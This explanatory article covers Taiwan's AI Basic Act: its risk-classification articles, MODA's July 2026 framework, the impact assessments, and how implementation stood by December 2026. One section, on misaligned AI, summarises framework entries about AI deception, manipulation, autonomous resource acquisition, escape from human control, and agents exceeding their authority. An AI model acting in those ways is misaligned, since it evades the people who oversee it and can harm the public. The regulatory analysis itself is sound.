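Lawyers who advise companies mostly responded favourably or with practical advice. Tseng, a partner at Lee and Li, calls the inclusion of accountability a significant milestone and says that the definition of AI closely follows the EU's. However, Taiwan's definition requires machine learning, which the EU's does not. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, tells clients that the Act imposes no immediate operational duties on them, but expects new rules on finance, health, employment and consumer protection within two years. It advises companies to start listing their AI systems and classifying the risks.

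Rights groups had criticized the bill well before the vote. The Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?*, written during the talks between the caucuses, said the bill claimed to put people first but offered only "seven vague principles". The foundation repeated its call for bans and enforceable rights, including the rights to an explanation of an automated decision and to an effective remedy.

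The Taiwan Association for Human Rights had criticised the 2024 draft for setting no procedures for the state's own AI. It pointed out that the justice ministry used AI to estimate offenders' risk of reoffending without making its method transparent. It also noted that the health insurance agency was working with Google on a model for diabetes risk, and that the source of the training data was unclear. Article 19 of the Act now requires agencies to assess the risks of such systems, but it does not entitle the offender or the patient to see the assessment or contest the result.

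In December 2025, the National Human Rights Commission, a public body whose opinions do not bind the government, described the Act as outline legislation that leaves the rules to the ministries. It found no mechanism to check whether the ministries would write and apply those rules. It asked for laws setting out how people can complain, go to court and get compensation when AI violates their rights, and for regular publication of such cases. It also regretted that the Act lets each sector authority set up test environments but creates no national scheme for them. The personal data commission, which was due by August 2025, did not yet exist.

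Defenders of a flexible law can point out that other countries have made the same choice. 章 groups Taiwan with the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, which rely on principles, and contrasts them with the EU and South Korea, whose AI laws carry penalties. The commission notes that Japan's 2025 law has no penalties either and depends on guidance and voluntary cooperation. Defenders can also argue that the health ministry and the financial regulator are better placed to write the rules than the drafters of a single statute, because a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's credit model raise different problems. Existing laws still apply to harmful AI, so it can be penalized even though the Act itself sets no penalties.

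The practical argument is a good reason to leave fines out of a basic act but a weaker reason to leave out rights. A right to an explanation could apply to both the hospital and the bank, and Taiwan's basic act on education already recognises students' rights. 章, who accepts that the Act is soft law, writes that its greatest flaw is the lack of defined rights, not the lack of penalties. The legislature even narrowed the text in one respect. The cabinet bill did not specify who must follow the seven principles, but Article 4 of the Presidential Office's text applies them to the government when it promotes AI, so nobody can now read them as duties of private developers.

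The Judicial Reform Foundation has meanwhile written its own Digital Bill of Rights. In 2026 the foundation was still inviting comments on version 1.1.

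## How the law classifies risk, and what was done with it in 2026

The Act attaches special duties to "high-risk" uses of AI but does not define the term. It leaves the definition to the sector authorities, which must follow a framework that MODA issued in July 2026. The NSTC's 2024 draft already included this arrangement. Later versions changed the rules on bans, liability and research.

### Three versions of the risk clauses

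| Question | 2024 draft | Cabinet bill | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies? | MODA writes a framework, and sector authorities may write rules based on it | Sector authorities must write rules where needed | The same, but they consult MODA on which products need warnings |
| Who can restrict or ban a use? | No explicit provision | The authorities that write the risk rules | Sector authorities |
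| Which uses need liability rules? | AI applications in general, according to risk | High-risk applications | High-risk applications |
| What research is exempt from them? | All activity before application | The same, except real-world testing and products or services | The same as the cabinet bill |

Every version requires the government to write rules later on whether the developer, the seller or the user pays when AI causes harm. The 2024 draft provided for remedies, compensation and insurance, and not only for high-risk AI, as Tseng and Huang of the firm Lee and Li wrote at the time. The firm's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act Comparison* nevertheless presents the cabinet bill as an advance on this point because it required remedies, compensation or insurance for high-risk AI.

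The duty to restrict or ban harmful uses was new in the cabinet bill. K&L Gates says the duty belongs to MODA, but the Act gives it to the sector authorities. The bill probably did too, since Lee and Li link the duty to writing risk rules, which was the sector authorities' job.

The research exemption was already in the 2024 draft, which excluded "any activities prior to applications" from the liability rules, according to Tseng and Huang. The cabinet added limits, which the Act keeps in Article 17, so K&L Gates is only partly right to list the exemption among the bill's differences from the draft. Under these limits, a company that tests a hiring tool on old applications would be exempt, but one that tests it on current applicants would not. The exemption covers only liability, so the other articles still apply to research.

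The legislature dropped a safeguard found in both earlier versions, an article on using standards or guidelines to make AI decisions easier to verify and to keep them under human control. The Presidential Office's text mentions human oversight only as a principle in Article 4, although Article 5 requires MODA and other agencies to provide or recommend tools for evaluating AI, after consulting industry, scholars, civil groups and lawyers.

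### How Articles 5, 16 and 17 work together

Article 5 lists the harms that the government should prevent, including harm to people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, damage to social order, national security or the environment, and unlawful discrimination or misinformation. Under Article 16, MODA must produce the risk classification framework, and the sector authorities must write rules that follow it. If AI causes one of the harms in Article 5, the authority must restrict or ban the use "in accordance with laws and regulations". The authority therefore needs another statute that gives it the power to do so, and if there is none, the legislature must first pass one. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk applications and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance.

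The duty to put warnings on high-risk products appears in the second paragraph of Article 5, which begins by requiring the government to act in the best interests of children. The duty could therefore be read as limited to products that affect children, and MODA's *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告* (2026), an assessment of AI's effects on children, describes it that way. Four months later, MODA applied the duty to high-risk uses in general in its framework. The broader reading fits the words better, since the clause on warnings refers to "AI products or systems" without mentioning children, but a company could still plausibly argue that the duty doesn't cover, for example, a credit model.

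The EU wrote its risk classification into the statute. *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？*, 郭戎晉's study of the EU's AI Act, describes four levels, with heavier duties as the risk rises: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. According to *欧盟人工智能法案* (2025), a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, the EU's law also lists prohibited practices and categories of high-risk systems, sets separate duties for the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and provides for fines. A company in the EU can look up whether its hiring software is high-risk, while a company in Taiwan has to wait for the labour ministry to decide. Taiwan's Act sets no fine for ignoring that decision.

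MODA chose this difference deliberately. According to *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照*, a blog post for security engineers (Fngi, 2026), MODA's deputy minister, Hou Yi-hsiu (侯宜秀), has publicly stressed that the framework "classifies" risks (分類) and does not "grade" them (分級) as the EU does. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the framework sorts risks by type but also treats any use that could cause serious harm as high-risk, which amounts to a scale with two grades.

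One reason to avoid the EU's approach is that a comprehensive law can fit the technology badly and have unintended effects, as 郭 warns. 郭 also points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to regulate before anyone knows what harm it will do. Another reason is that sector authorities can revise their rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But relying on sector authorities creates uncertainty, because two authorities may judge similar systems differently and an authority that does nothing leaves its sector without rules.

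### The framework of July 2026

MODA sent a draft to the cabinet in March 2026 and announced the final framework on 7 July, with immediate effect. The framework sets out how sector authorities should write their rules. Tseng, in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, calls it a rulebook for government agencies and notes that it does not bind AI developers or deployers, although later rules based on it will.

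The framework has four steps, and an authority must go through them separately for each use of AI in its sector:

1. List the uses. The authority describes what the AI does, the technology behind it, and who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by it.
2. Identify the risks. It checks the use against 20 types of risk and marks each one as present, absent or not applicable.
3. Assess them. It asks whether each risk could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment.
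4. Respond. It checks how well existing laws and measures deal with the risks and adds new ones where they fall short.

The 20 types fall into three groups. Eight concern flaws in the AI system itself: security holes, opacity, behaviour that departs from human intent, dangerous capabilities, privacy violations, infringement of intellectual property, discrimination, and false information. Six arise when people use AI: over-reliance, loss of human autonomy, illegal content, fraud and deepfakes, cyberattacks, and agents that exceed their authority. The last six affect society and the environment: reckless competition between companies or states, concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, damage to the value of human creative work, environmental harm, and "cognitive warfare", meaning large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

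At the third step, the authority may not count existing laws, administrative measures or technical safeguards. It considers those only at the fourth step, when it decides what else to require. A possibility of harm is enough, even if none has occurred. An AI system that controls a chemical plant would therefore be high-risk even if it had an excellent emergency shutdown.

Taken literally, the rule could make a large number of uses high-risk, because an appendix gives at least one example of serious harm for each of the 20 types. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "serious", so the authorities have a lot of discretion. They can also answer "hard to tell", in which case they must monitor the use and assess it again in the next review, but the duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply.

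The framework also narrows the ban in Article 16, which requires an authority to restrict or prohibit a use that causes one of the harms in Article 5. Under the framework, the authority does so only if current technology also cannot effectively manage or reduce the risk. This condition avoids banning a product that a simple repair would make safe, but it comes from MODA, not the legislature.

The framework excludes military uses, which remain under defence law. The Act contains no such exclusion. The appendix applies it inconsistently, because its examples of serious harm include a major defence decision system that nobody can audit.

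### Misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and agents

Three of the entries cover risks that AI safety researchers study. A3 concerns systems that depart from their developers' intentions or from social values because their goals were badly specified, with results that are hard to correct. A4 covers capabilities such as deception, manipulation, acquiring resources autonomously and developing new abilities. Designers may build these in, or a system may develop them by itself or learn them from its environment. According to the framework, misuse or loss of control of such a system could cause large-scale damage. B6 covers AI agents, which plan and use software tools to carry out long tasks. An agent may drift from its instructions and gain unauthorised access to systems, and several agents may trigger actions in one another that humans cannot stop in time.

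MODA revised this part of the list shortly before publication. A questionnaire it sent to experts in January 2026 had only 18 types, without B6 or cognitive warfare. The questionnaire's version of A3 included warnings that a badly designed reward could lead a system to threaten human interests, and that highly autonomous systems might enhance themselves and escape human control. The July text of A3 leaves this out, though A4 and B6 now cover some of it.

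The appendix gives examples for the entries. For A4, it lists an AI system that helps someone obtain information about controlled dangerous substances, and a paralysed national payment system. For B6, it lists agents that break into government systems, make unauthorised trades or give dangerous instructions in a hospital or factory. The examples for A3 are vaguer, such as systematic violations of personal dignity and damage to public ethical standards. A3 has no example under loss of life or national security, although an AI system that pursues the wrong goal could threaten both.

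The procedure suits these risks less well than it suits hiring or lending, because sector authorities assess particular uses in their own industries. The ability to deceive or to help with weapons belongs to a general-purpose model that people use in every industry, and the framework does not assign such models to any authority. 郭 notes that the EU added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act late in the drafting.

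### An example: screening job applicants

If an employer uses software that ranks applicants by comparing their CVs with those of past hires, the labour ministry is the sector authority.

In the first step, the ministry would record how the software works, where its data comes from, and how the developer, the employers who buy it and the applicants are involved as the people it affects. In the second, it would mark discrimination (A7) as present, because a model trained on past hiring decisions can learn the prejudice in them. It would probably also mark opacity and privacy. If employers follow the ranking without checking it, loss of human autonomy would apply too.

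At the third step, the appendix gives "systematic differential treatment" in recruitment as an example of serious harm to basic rights. The ministry would have to ignore the fact that discrimination is already illegal, so it would have good reason to answer yes, making the software high-risk. But the framework calls its examples illustrative and requires a judgement on each use, so a tool that only removes incomplete applications might not be high-risk.

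The ministry considers existing law at the fourth step. 林承志 (2026) explains in *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引* that the Employment Service Act bars employers from discriminating by sex, age, marital status or disability, among other grounds, and from demanding private information unrelated to the job. The implementing rules protect information such as credit records, genetic tests and plans to have children. But an applicant rejected by software may never learn why, so the ministry could reasonably judge this protection partial. It could then require employers to disclose their use of AI, have a third party audit the software, keep records or offer applicants a way to complain.

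The high-risk label would give the ministry two duties. Under Article 5, it would have to make the businesses it supervises attach a clear warning. The Act requires it to consult MODA before classifying the product for this purpose, a step the framework does not mention. Under Article 17, it would have to settle whether the employer or the software company is liable for a discriminatory ranking, and provide for a remedy, compensation or insurance. Until the ministry acts, the employer's obligations and the rejected applicant's remedies remain as they were before the Act.

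### The impact assessments

When the legislature passed the Act, it also adopted a resolution giving MODA and other ministries three months to assess AI's impact on children, human rights and gender equality. Under MODA's timetable, the cabinet was to send the reports to the legislature on 20 March 2026, just inside the deadline.

MODA consulted about 30 experts and received 38 valid questionnaires from experts and agencies. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios from 1 to 5, and MODA multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. The highest scores in the human rights assessment, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), were for cyberattacks that AI makes easier (19.11), illegal or harmful content (18.96) and deepfakes (18.60). For children, the top risk was deepfake fraud and sexual blackmail, followed by algorithms that push particular content at them. Deepfakes were among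 the top three risks in all three reports, which covered human rights, children and gender, according to the Central News Agency's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估* (2026).

The scores are a rough guide at best. MODA acknowledges that it had too little time to consult properly with people affected by AI, such as children and their carers, and that the experts had limited knowledge of some disadvantaged groups. It advises against using the scores alone to set priorities. The human rights report also contradicts itself on manipulation by AI. Its text describes this as one of the few scenarios in which experts rated the impact above the likelihood, but its table gives 3.67 for impact and 4.14 for likelihood.

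The experts' comments are more useful than the ranking. Discrimination, for example by hiring software, ranked only 14th of 18 in the human rights report, but the experts said it is spread over many individual cases and is hard to notice or prove. They also said an algorithm's flag can be practically final even when a human formally makes the decision, and cited welfare systems in the Netherlands and Denmark. In the children's report, they called for a way to complain in almost every scenario, and MODA described the lack of one as a gap in current governance.

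The framework meets that request only in part. Authorities "may" ask companies to consider complaint procedures, and must provide a remedy only for high-risk uses. The resolution also raised the idea of a permanent system of impact assessments, which the reports left for later study.

### Implementation by December 2026

Premier Cho Jung-tai announced the AI strategy committee on 21 May 2026 and said the NSTC would draft the first national outline for AI development, 鉅亨網 reported. Two weeks later, 再米's *政府AI治理應明定權責與補救程序* (2026), a reader's article in the Liberty Times, argued that the government should turn the division of work between ministries into procedures that citizens can understand, with clear responsibility and remedies.

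The framework addresses the first half of this criticism better than the second. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) states on its page about the framework that sector authorities keep final power and responsibility, and will turn the principles into binding rules for their fields. A citizen can therefore tell which ministry ought to act, but still has no procedure for making it act. In its human rights report, MODA responds to the broader worry about gaps by saying that the constitution, data protection law and employment law continue to apply to AI. That is true, but the framework's fourth step assumes that existing law will sometimes be insufficient.

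Progress on the government's own use of AI is hard to judge. Article 19, which covers agencies that use AI, is almost unchanged from the 2024 draft. It sets no method or deadline for the risk assessments and does not require agencies to publish them. The framework does little to fill this gap because it is designed for ministries that supervise industries.

Hospitals have some of the most detailed arrangements. The health ministry (衛生福利部) promotes "responsible AI centres" that assess a system before a hospital adopts it, test it locally, check it for bias, monitor it afterwards and keep a register, according to its *負責任 AI 執行中心 FAQ*. The ministry argues that international codes set fairness and transparency as goals but give hospitals no procedures for achieving them.

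The labour ministry has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the minister, Hung Sun-han (洪申翰), told EU officials that the ministry was planning guidelines on AI at work to deal with discrimination and transparency. On 6 October Hou said that MODA and the labour ministry would publish them that month. They would cover recruitment, appraisal, monitoring and the choice of whom to lay off, but would carry no penalties for the time being. The ministries did not publish them in October. On 2 December Hung promised them for the middle of the month, and an official gave the date as 15 December, according to 報新聞's *薪資揭露修法草案年底前公布 勞動部AI指引12月中出爐* (2026).

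Hung said the guidelines would fit within the Act's risk framework and that the ministry would keep revising them. Lin Shu-fen (林淑芬), a DPP legislator, said at the same hearing that companies already use AI for the first screening of job applicants, and warned of biased algorithms, opaque criteria and surveillance of staff. The committee passed Lin's proposal as a resolution. Guidelines without penalties may still help a careful employer, but they would not settle who is liable for a discriminatory ranking, which Article 17 requires for high-risk AI.

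MODA also continued to promote AI. In July it added about 20 million tokens (fragments of text) in the Hakka language to a national collection of training data, and in September it asked authors and publishers to contribute works under signed licences. Meanwhile, the risk that experts had ranked first in March was growing. According to 鉅亨網, the cybersecurity institute under MODA reported on 3 December that attackers had been using AI since the middle of the year to scan and attack government agencies and companies indiscriminately. The institute advised companies to reduce their exposure and repair flaws faster. Rules for supervised industries do little against criminals, who will not comply with requirements such as attaching warnings to software.

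No sector authority appears to have formally declared any use of AI high-risk by early December 2026, five months after the framework took effect. Without such a decision, the duties to warn users and provide remedies do not apply to any use of AI.
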